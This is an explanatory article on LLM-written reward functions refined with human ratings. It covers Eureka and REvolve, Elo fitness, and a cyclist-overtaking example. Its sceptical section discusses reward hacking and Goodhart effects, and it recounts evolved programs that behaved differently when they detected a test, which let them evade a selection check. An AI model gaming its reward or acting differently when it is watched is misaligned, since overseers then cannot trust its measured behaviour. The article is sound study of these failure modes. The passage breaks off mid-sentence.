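# Can automated reward search with human feedback produce behaviour that matches human norms?

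## What reward search is and what it means to match a human norm

Reward search is a family of methods for designing the scoring rule from which a reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour. The agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Traditionally, engineers wrote the scoring rule by hand. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write many candidate rules, trained an agent on each, and kept the rules whose agents did best. In some versions, people watch the agents and decide what counts as best. Researchers disagree about whether this process produces behaviour that meets the standards people hold one another to, such as courteous driving or gentle handling of a patient.

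### Agents, policies and rewards

Suppose a car in a driving simulator comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. The program that drives the car is called the agent. Many times a second, it receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the car's speed, its place in the lane and the distance to the cyclist. The agent then picks an action, such as a steering angle and a pressure on the accelerator. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and before training it steers more or less at random.

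The reward function is usually a short piece of code that scores each step. A simple one for this car might add a point for every metre of progress, take off a thousand for a collision and take off a little for jerky steering. The car then drives the same roads thousands of times while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, training under a reward function $R$ looks for the policy

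$$\pi_R = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that chance can vary, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. Nothing else about the task enters the calculation. The reward function just described has no term for the gap between car and bicycle, so a pass at twenty centimetres earns as much as a pass at two metres.

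Designers tend to discover such omissions by watching the agent. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes a designer who punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise it. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, describe the routine that usually follows. The designer starts with a simple reward such as distance travelled, trains a policy, watches the result, adds a term or changes a weight, and trains again until the agent behaves as intended. Without such corrections, a simulated humanoid that should run may flail its arms or roll along the ground. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of published reward-search methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reports that people in the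 field jokingly call this routine "graduate student descent".

### Why reward and fitness differ

The designer in that routine makes two kinds of judgement. One goes into the reward function, which scores the agent moment by moment. The other is the verdict on the finished policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, called the verdict fitness and used it to define what a good reward function is. In the notation that later work has settled on, the reward design problem is to find

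$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

In this expression, $R$ is one reward function from a set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in environment $M$ under that reward. $F$ is the fitness of the policy, and the best reward function $R^*$ is the one whose policies have the highest fitness on average. The agent never learns from $F$ directly, because the search uses fitness only to choose which reward functions to keep.

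Singh and colleagues built a small simulated world to show why training an agent directly on fitness can fail. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. One that rewarded being fed and gave zero for everything else did very badly. The best one penalised the agent by 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but by only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it included a small penalty for thirst that is not in the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty. Its size mattered, because when the reward favoured not being thirsty too strongly, the agent drank when it should have been eating.

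Sorg attributes the gap to the agent's limits. A learner with unlimited foresight could work from the designer's true goal, but a limited one benefits from more immediate rewards. A chess program, for example, may learn faster if it is rewarded for capturing the opponent's queen, even though the designer cares only about winning. For the overtaking car, fitness could be a single score at the end of the drive, but a reward function the car can learn from has to score the approach, the move out, the gap it leaves and the return to the lane.

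The definition does not specify where $F$ comes from. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and in the grid world fitness was one line of arithmetic. Considerate driving has no such ready formula. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that anyone who could write a good fitness measure could write a good reward function just as easily. The grid world is evidence against this as a general rule, since its fitness was trivial to state but finding the reward took an exhaustive search. They are still right on the narrower point that people can often judge driving they could not specify, and that a search can use those judgements in place of a formula.

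### The search loop

Most methods now in use share one loop, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes its stages. A language model first takes a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. For the car, these might differ in how heavily they weigh speed, smoothness and distance from the bicycle. Because training takes a lot of computation, the system may then discard programs that crash or that rank recorded failures above recorded successes. Each remaining program serves as the reward for a full training run, which produces one policy.

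The system then runs each policy and gets its fitness from a benchmark score, a model judge or a group of human raters. Some methods keep only the winner, while others keep a varied population to avoid settling too early on one idea. The language model revises the surviving code using any feedback from the judging, and the loop repeats. In the comparison's main experiments, most methods wrote eight reward functions a round for five rounds, so each search trained forty policies. The choice of which reward function to keep can matter a lot. Eureka, an early and much-copied system of this type, wrote eight reward functions in one round on a simulated button-pressing task. The best gave a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst gave one that never succeeded.

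The loop is older than language models. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a coarse grid of values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, alters and recombines them, and retains the fittest. In the same food-and-water world, the evolved reward programs beat the best one from the exhaustive search, and adding irrelevant variables slowed the evolution only a little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) gave a fuller treatment and suggested that such a search might help when environments are varied or changing, or when agents have little time to learn.

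Faust and colleagues ran a narrower search, keeping the terms of an existing reward function and varying only the weights. They trained up to 1,000 agents per search, a hundred at a time. On the hardest of their four tasks, a running humanoid, the gain over tuning the learning algorithm's own settings was 489 per cent. Their results also bear on norms, because searching for a plain task goal and searching for the standard multi-part score gave broadly similar performance but different styles of movement. In the videos, one humanoid jumped and fell in a loop, and another rose steadily to just above kneeling.

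A language model mostly helps by proposing better reward functions. Hazra and colleagues describe the older evolutionary methods as "blind" because their starting points and alterations are random and use no knowledge of the task. A search over weights cannot add a term for the gap to the cyclist if no engineer supplied one, and genetic programming could find it only by chance. A language model that reads "overtake the cyclist considerately" can write the term in its first draft, and can respond to a comment that the car came too close. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, uses a language model to carry out the older evolutionary operations. The model mutates a reward program to fix a particular weakness, or crosses two programs to combine their strengths, and new random candidates keep the population varied.

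The advantage may come mostly from the first round or two. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from further rounds. It suggests this is because most of the generated programs are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. If that is right, a search that began with a language model's knowledge of driving ends up mainly adjusting weights, much as Faust and colleagues did in 2019.

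People can enter this loop at several points, and it matters which. In REvolve, raters watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one or call a tie. REvolve converts their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses these as fitness scores to decide which reward functions survive and which policy wins. The raters also tick boxes for what was good or bad about the driving, and the language model receives this feedback for its next draft. Other systems ask people for written criticism of a video, or have models make the comparisons and ask a person only to comment on the winner. Many systems involve no people while the search runs.

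A rater's comments change what the model writes next, while their comparisons determine which behaviour the search keeps. If a rater ticks a box for "too close to the cyclist" but keeps voting for the smoother of two cars, and the smoother car is the one that passes closer, the search will still keep the close pass.

### Four claims about one overtaking manoeuvre

Suppose a search of this kind has finished, and the car trained on the winning reward passes the cyclist at 28 miles per hour, leaving a gap of one metre. It does not touch the bicycle, brake sharply or wobble. A report on this result could make four different claims, which people writing on the subject often confuse.

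The weakest sense of matching a human norm is that the car completed the task. If the instruction was to pass the cyclist without a collision, the car followed it, and a simulator can confirm this automatically.

A second claim is that raters preferred this behaviour. They compared cars in pairs, so a high Elo rating means only that a car beat the others in the pool. If every car in the pool passed within a metre, the top-rated one did too. The rating also depends on what the raters paid attention to, which in half a minute of video could easily be the smoothness of the ride.

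The car may also have looked natural. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats naturalness as a separate rating from completion, and defines it as how closely the behaviour fits the rater's expectations of how the task should be done. Those expectations can come from experience, so a rater who sees drivers squeeze past bicycles every morning may find a one-metre gap ordinary.

The pass was smooth, popular and ordinary-looking, but it broke a norm by leaving half a metre too little space. In the United Kingdom, Rule 163 in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 miles per hour, and more at higher speeds. A driver who cannot leave that much room should wait behind. British Cycling's *Highway Code* (2022) welcomed the 1.5-metre figure, and says that a close pass can be terrifying for the cyclist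 and that many people stop cycling because of such passes. The clip does not show the cyclist's view unless someone put a camera there.

Behaviour can also match a norm and still be rated poorly. On a narrow lane, the same rule would require the car to stay behind the cyclist until the road widened. Raters watching the clip would see a car failing to overtake and might well mark it down as timid, even though it would be the only car in the pool following the rule.

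An engineer could write the published figure of 1.5 metres into the reward function and skip the raters, which would be a helpful and obvious step for this rule. But the figure covers only part of the rule. Drivers should also allow more room at night and in bad weather, and leave "more space" above 30 miles per hour, for which the Code gives no number. They should move past quickly once they have started, and not cut in afterwards. Rule 169 adds that they should not hold up a long queue, which can conflict with waiting behind a bicycle. The Code uses "should" throughout and lists no statute beneath, unlike the "MUST NOT" that governs crossing a solid white line. Much of the rule therefore rests on drivers' shared sense of what they owe other people on the road. Gentle handling of a patient has no published figure equivalent to the 1.5 metres.

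The norm also differs from the other three claims in scope. A clip shows one pass on one road. Under any theory of norms, a car that follows this norm also leaves room in the rain, at forty miles an hour, and on roads where nobody is filming.

Any of the four could serve as $F$ in the reward design problem, and the search will optimise whichever one its designers choose. Hazra and colleagues represent the view that people recognise considerate driving even when they cannot define it, so a search that uses their judgement as its fitness will produce it. Sceptics hold that a thorough search finds whatever its judges reward, including passes that only look wide enough on video. Others object that even judges who never misread a clip would be recording what they like, whereas a norm is a standard that road users, including the cyclist, expect of one another.

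## The case that human judgement can steer the search to the right behaviour

Supporters of human-guided reward search point out that most experienced drivers could not write down exactly how much to slow for a child standing beside a parked van, but they notice when someone else gets it wrong. Hazra and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell, and argue that good driving is knowledge of this kind.

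Specialists also report difficulty designing reward functions. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92 per cent said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent said the resulting rewards were suboptimal.

Supporters propose that people judge the finished behaviour and a language model writes the reward function. They give the model this job because it was trained on a great deal of text about how people behave and can turn a complaint such as "too jerky" into a change in the code.

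The division also saves a great deal of human effort. In Hazra and colleagues' driving experiment, a full search trained 112 policies for 500,000 steps each. The raters made 1,400 comparisons, whereas scoring the driving step by step would have required 56 million scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a better-known method, also saves effort, but does so by training a neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two behaviours people will prefer and using its predictions as the reward. Hazra and colleagues object that a reward model for driving videos would need far more data, citing a common video-recognition network that trains on 650,000 clips. The comparison is rough because that network learns to classify videos, not to predict preferences. Hazra and colleagues also prefer to keep the reward as program code, which they consider easier to interpret than a neural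 network.

### How REvolve breeds reward functions

REvolve, the system that Hazra and colleagues built on this argument, begins by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write 16 reward functions. The prompt describes the task and lists the quantities the simulator supplies. For driving, these include the car's speed, its last four steering angles, its distance from the intended path, the distance to the nearest object in front, and whether it has hit anything. The researchers used unfamiliar variable names and did not mention the simulator, AirSim, to keep the model from recalling a published reward. Each reward function adds up several components, and the model sets their number and form.

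This list limits what the search can learn from people. The prompt restricts the model to the listed variables, and only two of them, the collision record and the distance ahead, concern other road users. A rater might object that the car passed too close to something beside it, but the model would have no measurement of that gap to use in a reward. An engineer could easily add one, but someone would first have to realise that the gap mattered, and the raters' judgement was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

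Once the 16 policies have been trained and the raters have judged them, REvolve randomly assigns the reward programs to 13 groups, called islands. It combines programs only with others on the same island, so a design that does well early cannot take over the whole population at once. Occasionally, a program migrates to another island. With 16 programs on 13 islands, each island starts with little more than one program on average. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reduced the number of islands to three for its smaller searches so that each would have enough programs.

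To make each new program, REvolve chooses mutation or crossover with equal probability. It then picks an island, favouring those with higher average fitness, and picks parents from that island, again favouring higher fitness. In mutation, GPT-4 Turbo changes a single component of one parent, such as the penalty for abrupt steering. In crossover, it combines the components that seem to work best from two parents. The prompt also includes the raters' comments on the driving that the parents produced.

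The new program then trains its own policy and joins the island only if that policy's fitness is at least the island's average. A stricter rule, such as requiring each new program to beat the island's best, would leave less variety. Eureka is stricter still, keeping only the best reward function from each round.

Hazra and colleagues regard those discards as waste. Suppose that one car brakes gently but drifts in its lane, while another steers well but brakes hard. Crossover can combine the first car's braking term with the second car's steering term, whereas a search that kept only one of the two would have to rediscover the other's useful term. The researchers tested whether this matters by running the driving search with mutation alone, with crossover alone and with both. The combination did best and mutation alone did worst. In the main experiments, most of the improvement came in the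 first five of the seven generations.

### Turning votes into fitness

The Elo formula turns the raters' choices into fitness scores. Every policy starts at 1500. When policies $A$ and $B$ meet, their current ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ give $A$ an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

and the vote then changes $A$'s rating to

$$\sigma_A + K\,(f - E_A)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rater preferred $A$, 0 if the rater preferred $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. The constant $K$ controls how far a single vote can move a rating, and Hazra and colleagues set it to 32.

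Suppose a rater compares two new policies that both start at 1500. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains $32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 16$ points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. When the ratings differ, the change depends on how surprising the result is. A policy rated 1600 has an expected score of about 0.76 against one rated 1400, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins but loses about 24 if the rater prefers its opponent.

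Raters who choose between pairs don't have to keep adjusting a scale. They would if they gave marks out of ten, because nearly every car drives badly early in a search and most drive tolerably later. REvolve also compares policies from different generations and recalculates all the ratings at the end of each generation. Without those comparisons, ratings from the first generation and the seventh would not be on the same scale.

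Ten raters each judged 20 pairs per generation, making 1,400 judgements over seven generations. In each generation's 200 judgements, the 16 new policies could each appear at most 25 times on average, and fewer if some pairs included older policies. Computing was the heavier burden. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so the researchers report results from only two random seeds (repetitions with different random starting points).

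### What the raters preferred

For the final test, Hazra and colleagues brought in raters who had taken no part in the search. The raters compared the best policies from five methods: two versions of REvolve, two versions of Eureka, and a reward function written by experts. In one version of REvolve and Eureka, people supplied the fitness and the comments. In the other, a hand-written formula supplied the fitness, and training statistics replaced the comments. For driving, the raters also compared the policies with an expert human who drove in the simulator. The researchers ran the same test on a simulated humanoid that had to run and a robot hand that had to open a door.

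| Policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with raters | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with raters | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The driving result is the most striking. REvolve's car finished 11 points behind the human driver, and putting that gap into the Elo formula gives

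$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-11/400}} \approx 0.52$$

so the human driver would be expected to win about 52 per cent of comparisons between the two. The 178 points between REvolve and the expert-written reward correspond to REvolve winning about 74 per cent.

The comparison of each system with and without raters matters more for the supporters' argument. Both REvolve and Eureka did better with raters on all three tasks. The gaps run from 46 to 123 points, so the version with raters would win between 57 and 67 per cent of direct comparisons. Since the final raters were new, the search had not simply learned the tastes of the people who guided it. The comparison can't establish which part of the human contribution helped. The automatic versions had neither the raters' votes nor their comments, so the improvement could have come mostly from better selection or mostly from better drafts.

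The search method also had a large effect. In driving, REvolve without human raters finished 30 points above Eureka with human raters. On the humanoid task, Eureka with human raters finished ahead, and on the door task the two were almost level.

The near-tie with the human driver is weaker evidence than it looks. A single vote between equally rated policies moves each rating by 16 points, which is more than the gap between the human and REvolve's car. If one more rater had compared the two and chosen the car, the car would have been rated about 1592 and the human about 1570. Hazra and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings. The results suggest that these raters found the two about equally good, and both clearly better than the car with the expert-written reward.

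A rating among six policies also doesn't measure how good any of them is by an outside standard. Elo points pass from loser to winner, so the average stays at 1500 however well or badly the group drives. The human driver in the first column and the running humanoid in the second are both rated 1586, but these ratings aren't comparable because the two were never matched against each other. To learn whether REvolve's car follows the rules for overtaking, someone would have to measure its overtaking, or at least include a car known to follow them in the comparison. The human driver partly fills that role, but one expert driving in a simulator may not show how a courteous driver behaves, even if the driving is skilled.

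### The hand-written driving score

It is awkward that Hazra and colleagues, despite their doubts about hand-written fitness measures, wrote one for the driving experiment, used it to select rewards in the automatic version of REvolve, and plotted every method's progress on it.

The formula gives −1 for a collision and also penalises extreme speeds and straying several metres from the planned path. Otherwise, it averages a speed score and a position score, each between 0 and 1. The speed score is 1 when the car is travelling at 8 to 11.5 metres per second, or roughly 18 to 26 miles per hour. The position score is 1 within half a metre of the planned path and 0 at a metre or more.

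Elo ratings from separate searches have no common scale, because the policies in one search never meet those in another, so the researchers used a formula to compare the searches. REvolve with raters did not use the formula to select anything, and the raters were not thinking about it. It still scored higher on the formula than REvolve without raters, which selected for that score. Only the human driver did better. This result supports the case for human feedback, although two seeds are too few to say how reliably it would beat direct selection.

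The result also suggests that good driving in this experiment relied less on tacit knowledge than the argument requires. The prompt to GPT-4 Turbo specified a speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, smooth driving, no crashes, and a position as close as possible to the centre of the road. The instructions therefore already included much of what raters might have been expected to recognise but not be able to define, some of it in numbers. The human driver ranked first and REvolve second under both the formula and the raters' judgements, so the experiment contains no clear case in which people valued something that the formula missed.

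Considerate overtaking could have been such a case. Under this formula, a car that moved a metre off its planned path to give a cyclist room would lose its whole position score, and so half its total, while it stayed out. Raters might well have preferred that car to one that squeezed past. But the traffic Hazra and colleagues describe consists of parked cars, moving cars and animals, so this conflict between the formula and the raters may never have come up.

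The expert-written reward was not an especially strong baseline either. It had four fixed terms, for position, speed, smoothness and the distance ahead, and the researchers list 17 sets of weights they tried. REvolve, by contrast, trained 112 policies on reward programs whose terms could change completely. Its winning reward also beat the expert's when the researchers used it to train new cars in two other simulated settings, so its advantage probably wasn't limited to one road. Still, an expert who had 112 attempts and could rewrite the terms after watching each result might have closed some of the gap.

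### Eureka and the running humanoid

A task on which people and the automatic score disagree would test the supporters' argument better. Ma and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with Eureka, which preceded REvolve and mostly ran without raters.

In each round of Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions without access to the benchmark's own reward function, and the benchmark's success formula gives each one a score. GPT-4 then receives the best one with a written summary of how each of its components changed during training. The summary can show, for example, that a penalty stayed near zero and had no effect. Eureka runs this five-round search five separate times, for a total of 400 reward functions per task. When Ma and colleagues removed the figures for individual components and gave the model only the overall score, average performance on one of the two sets of tasks fell by 28.6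 per cent.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat those of the researchers who designed the tasks in 83 per cent of cases, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The average uses a scale where 0 is the result of training on the bare success measure and 1 is the result of training with the researchers' reward. Ma and colleagues capped the score for each task at 3 to limit the effect of outliers. Eureka also wrote the rewards that trained a simulated hand to spin a pen continuously, which Ma and colleagues describe as a first.

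These headline figures measure whether the robot did the task. In one task, two hands have to pass an object between them, and the policy succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its target, whether the throw was gentle or violent.

Two of the findings support dividing the work between people and a language model. Most of Eureka's successful rewards bore little resemblance to the experts' rewards, and a few tended to go down where the experts' went up. Ma and colleagues also started some searches from a human-written reward, and the results were better than those from either the human reward or Eureka's usual search alone. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them into a reward. If so, it makes sense to ask people what behaviour they want to see and have the model write the code.

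In the separate experiment with human feedback, a humanoid learned to run. The benchmark measures its forward speed, not how the running looks. Ma and colleagues changed the loop so that the model wrote only one reward function per round, and a person's comments on the running replaced the automatic summary. The comments were deliberately colloquial so that people without technical knowledge could give them. The researchers then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human feedback and one of the humanoid that Eureka had produced by maximising the benchmark score.

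A large majority of the 20 people preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran somewhat more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. Unlike in the driving experiment, the automatic score and people favoured different policies, and a few rounds of plain-language criticism were enough to produce the behaviour that people liked better.

All 20 students compared the same two policies, so the vote shows that people preferred one particular humanoid to another, but not how often the method would produce a preferred one. The students also took no part in the search. They confirmed a result that someone else's comments had shaped, whereas REvolve's raters decided which reward functions survived. The vote supports the claim about naturalness, which concerns how running ought to look. It doesn't bear on the claim about norms, because the humanoid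 ran alone across an empty plane, with nobody it could treat well or badly.

### Letting people decide which behaviours count as different

In both systems, raters can choose only among the behaviours that the search produces. Other research uses human judgement to widen that range.

It builds on quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The search divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it finds in each. In a driving search, each cell might cover a different overtaking gap, so the result would include the best car that passes at half a metre, the best at one metre and the best at two. Normally, an engineer has to decide in advance which differences define the cells.

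Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, replaced that decision with human judgements of similarity. A person sees three solutions and says which of the second and third is more like the first. The system represents each solution as a point $z$ in a space with only a few dimensions, and adjusts the positions to fit the answers. If the person says that the first solution is more like the second than the third, the adjustment reduces

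$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a fixed margin. The expression reaches zero once the third point is farther from the first than the second is, by at least $m$. The dimensions of the finished space then define the cells. As the search finds better solutions, the system asks for more judgements and updates the space, since the differences that matter among good solutions may not be the ones that stood out among random early attempts.

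The new method works directly on solutions, with no reward program in between. In one test, where the solutions were policies for steering a small robot through a maze, it scored 42.0 on a combined measure of quality and variety, against 42.7 for a search that was given the correct way to tell the policies apart. In another test, finding positions for a robot arm, it scored 72.5 against 74.8. A version that collected all its judgements at the start reached only 54.5, so collecting them throughout the search clearly helped.

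In both of those tests, however, a formula based on distance took the place of a human judge. Only a third test, on generating pictures from a text prompt, used real human judgements, and it did so through a model trained on people's earlier answers. In a blind study with 50 participants, 58.4 per cent of responses favoured the new method's sets of pictures, 31.9 per cent favoured a standard method's, and the rest were undecided. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) applied a similar idea to a suite of test problems for quality-diversity search. It found that the differences its system learned from human answers matched people's requirements much better than those it learned from the data alone.

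These results make it plausible that people could guide a search towards a useful range of driving styles. They support the main argument less directly than REvolve's do, because people judged only similarity, and a separate formula still chose the best solution in each cell. For overtaking, the natural combination, which neither study tried, would be to use similarity judgements to make sure that wide, patient passes reach the raters, and then let the raters vote.

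### Later comparisons leave out the raters

REvolve has become a standard baseline for newer systems, but other researchers mostly run it without human feedback. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, call the human feedback costly and replace it with automatic feedback from the simulator because they want a fully autonomous system. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, also use the automated version, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks REvolve's reward functions by benchmark score. This is a legitimate use of REvolve, since Hazra and colleagues published an automatic version themselves. These comparisons test whether breeding a population of reward programs is a good way to search, but they don't test the value of human judgement.

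Results conflict even on whether REvolve's search is better than Eureka's. Chang and colleagues found that REvolve averaged 1.85 and Eureka 1.46 on six robot tasks, on a scale where 1 is the result with an expert's reward. Li and colleagues tested both on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands and found average success rates of 65.5 per cent for REvolve and 79.2 per cent for Eureka. The two groups used different language models and different tasks, either of which could explain the conflict. REvolve's consistent lead over Eureka in the original paper may not carry over to other settings, which makes it more important to know how much the raters contribute on their own.

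*DriveMind* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for driving, comes closer to the original experiment. It lists both versions of REvolve among the systems it compares. But it describes the human version as testing reward functions on a small set of driving recordings that people had already annotated. In the original, people watched the new policies that each generation produced, so they could react to behaviour nobody had seen before.

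No independent group appears to have repeated the driving experiment with new raters. The time raters would have to spend is unlikely to be the whole reason. If each rater watched two 35-second clips one after the other, 1,400 judgements would take about 27 hours of viewing, shared among ten people per generation. Training the policies for the same search would occupy 16 graphics processors for about 350 hours. The greater inconvenience is probably that the search has to stop after every generation until the raters have finished, and that a research group comparing six systems on ten tasks would need to recruit people repeatedly.

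Leaving people out also has a drawback, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their system works entirely from text, such as scores, training curves and error messages, and they note that this text may not show when a policy scores well by moving unnaturally. A rater watching half a minute of video would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

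## The case that the search learns the judge's errors

A rater who would notice an unnatural movement can still misjudge which of two cars drives better. Sceptics of reward search accept that most such mistakes are small, but they worry that a search that tries many candidates and keeps the best-rated one is especially likely to select one that the mistakes favoured.

The argument starts from the premise that every judge errs. Raters get tired and disagree with one another, and a formula always leaves something out. The second premise is that the search selects using only the judge's scores, so it keeps whatever scores highest. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the judge erred in its favour, so the top of the ranking will contain more than its share of overrated candidates. The search therefore selects partly for the judge's errors. Reinforcement learning generally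 relies on the opposite assumption, that a higher measured reward corresponds to better behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) states this assumption explicitly.

### How much of the winner's score is error

Let a policy's judged score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its real quality and $X$ is the judge's error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a search keeps the highest-scoring of 112 candidates, as many as REvolve trained, the winner's judged score will average about 3.6, but its real quality will average only about 1.8.

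Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this result. With both averages at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\; u$$

When quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. A perfect judge would have found a candidate about 2.5 units above average.

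If the error has four times the variance, the fraction drops to one fifth. The winner's judged score rises to about 5.7 units, while its real quality falls to about 1.1. Because a less reliable judge gives the winner a higher score, a high winning score isn't evidence that the search went well.

But in this model, a larger search still finds a better winner on average. With 1,120 candidates, the winner's judged score averages about 4.6 and its real quality about 2.3, up from 1.8. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can never make real quality fall as the judged score rises. This version of the argument therefore predicts that the winner will be worse than its score suggests, but not that searching harder will make behaviour worse.

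REvolve also breeds new reward functions from earlier ones instead of drawing each independently, so errors that raters share can build up over its seven generations. If a car wins because raters consistently overrate smooth driving, the smoothness term in its reward function passes to the next generation, where it wins again. A few lucky votes can also make a car win, but the reward functions bred from its own do not inherit the luck, so the effect of such votes should tend to fade.

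### Errors that are occasionally enormous

A larger search can produce a worse winner when a few errors are very large. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a simulator fault that adds dozens to thousands of units to its score, and the other errors stay as before. A search of 11 candidates has about a one-in-ten chance of including a faulty one, and its winner's real quality averages about 1.0. With 112 candidates, the chance is about two in three, and the average drops to about 0.6. With 1,120, a faulty candidate is almost certain to win. Because the fault is unrelated to quality, the winner is then on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

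A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average real quality of candidates whose judged score passes a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. They prove that if the judge's error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality and sufficiently more prone to extremes than quality is, this average approaches the average quality of all candidates. They also prove that it grows without bound if the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit.

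Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this failure, which is a point in favour of human raters. One vote in REvolve can move a rating by at most 32 points, however impressive the clip. Hazra and colleagues' hand-written fitness formula for driving cannot exceed 1, but their humanoid formula is the average forward speed over a run without a fall, which has no upper limit. If a simulator fault flung the humanoid forward, that formula could score the run far above any legitimate one, whereas human raters would see that the humanoid was flying through the air.

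Searches have found faults like this many times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by growing into tall towers that never moved. He then switched to measuring the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw that each had a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

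Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to the test's distinctive inputs by not copying. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed advantage only some of the time, so many of them still passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population. A norm is supposed to hold whether or not anyone is watching, but this selection rule favoured programs that behaved differently under test.

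Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches go wrong. But they confirm that a search can find errors its designer never imagined. Krcah's case also shows how easily a person can recognise an exploit that scores as a success.

### When a reward function can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward function, or proxy, in place of the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

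$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose one car moves well out to pass a cyclist, leaving 1.5 metres, while another stays nearly straight and leaves one metre. A proxy that rewards progress and penalises steering scores the second car higher, while a true reward that accounts for the cyclist's safety scores the first higher. This disagreement makes the proxy hackable. If no two policies produce such a disagreement, the proxy is unhackable, and raising a policy's proxy reward can never lower its true reward.

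Skalse and colleagues prove that this safety is almost never available. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and reward functions that score each step separately. It applies to the set of all stationary policies, which choose each action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Two reward functions are unhackable over that set only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The same result holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

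The reason is that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

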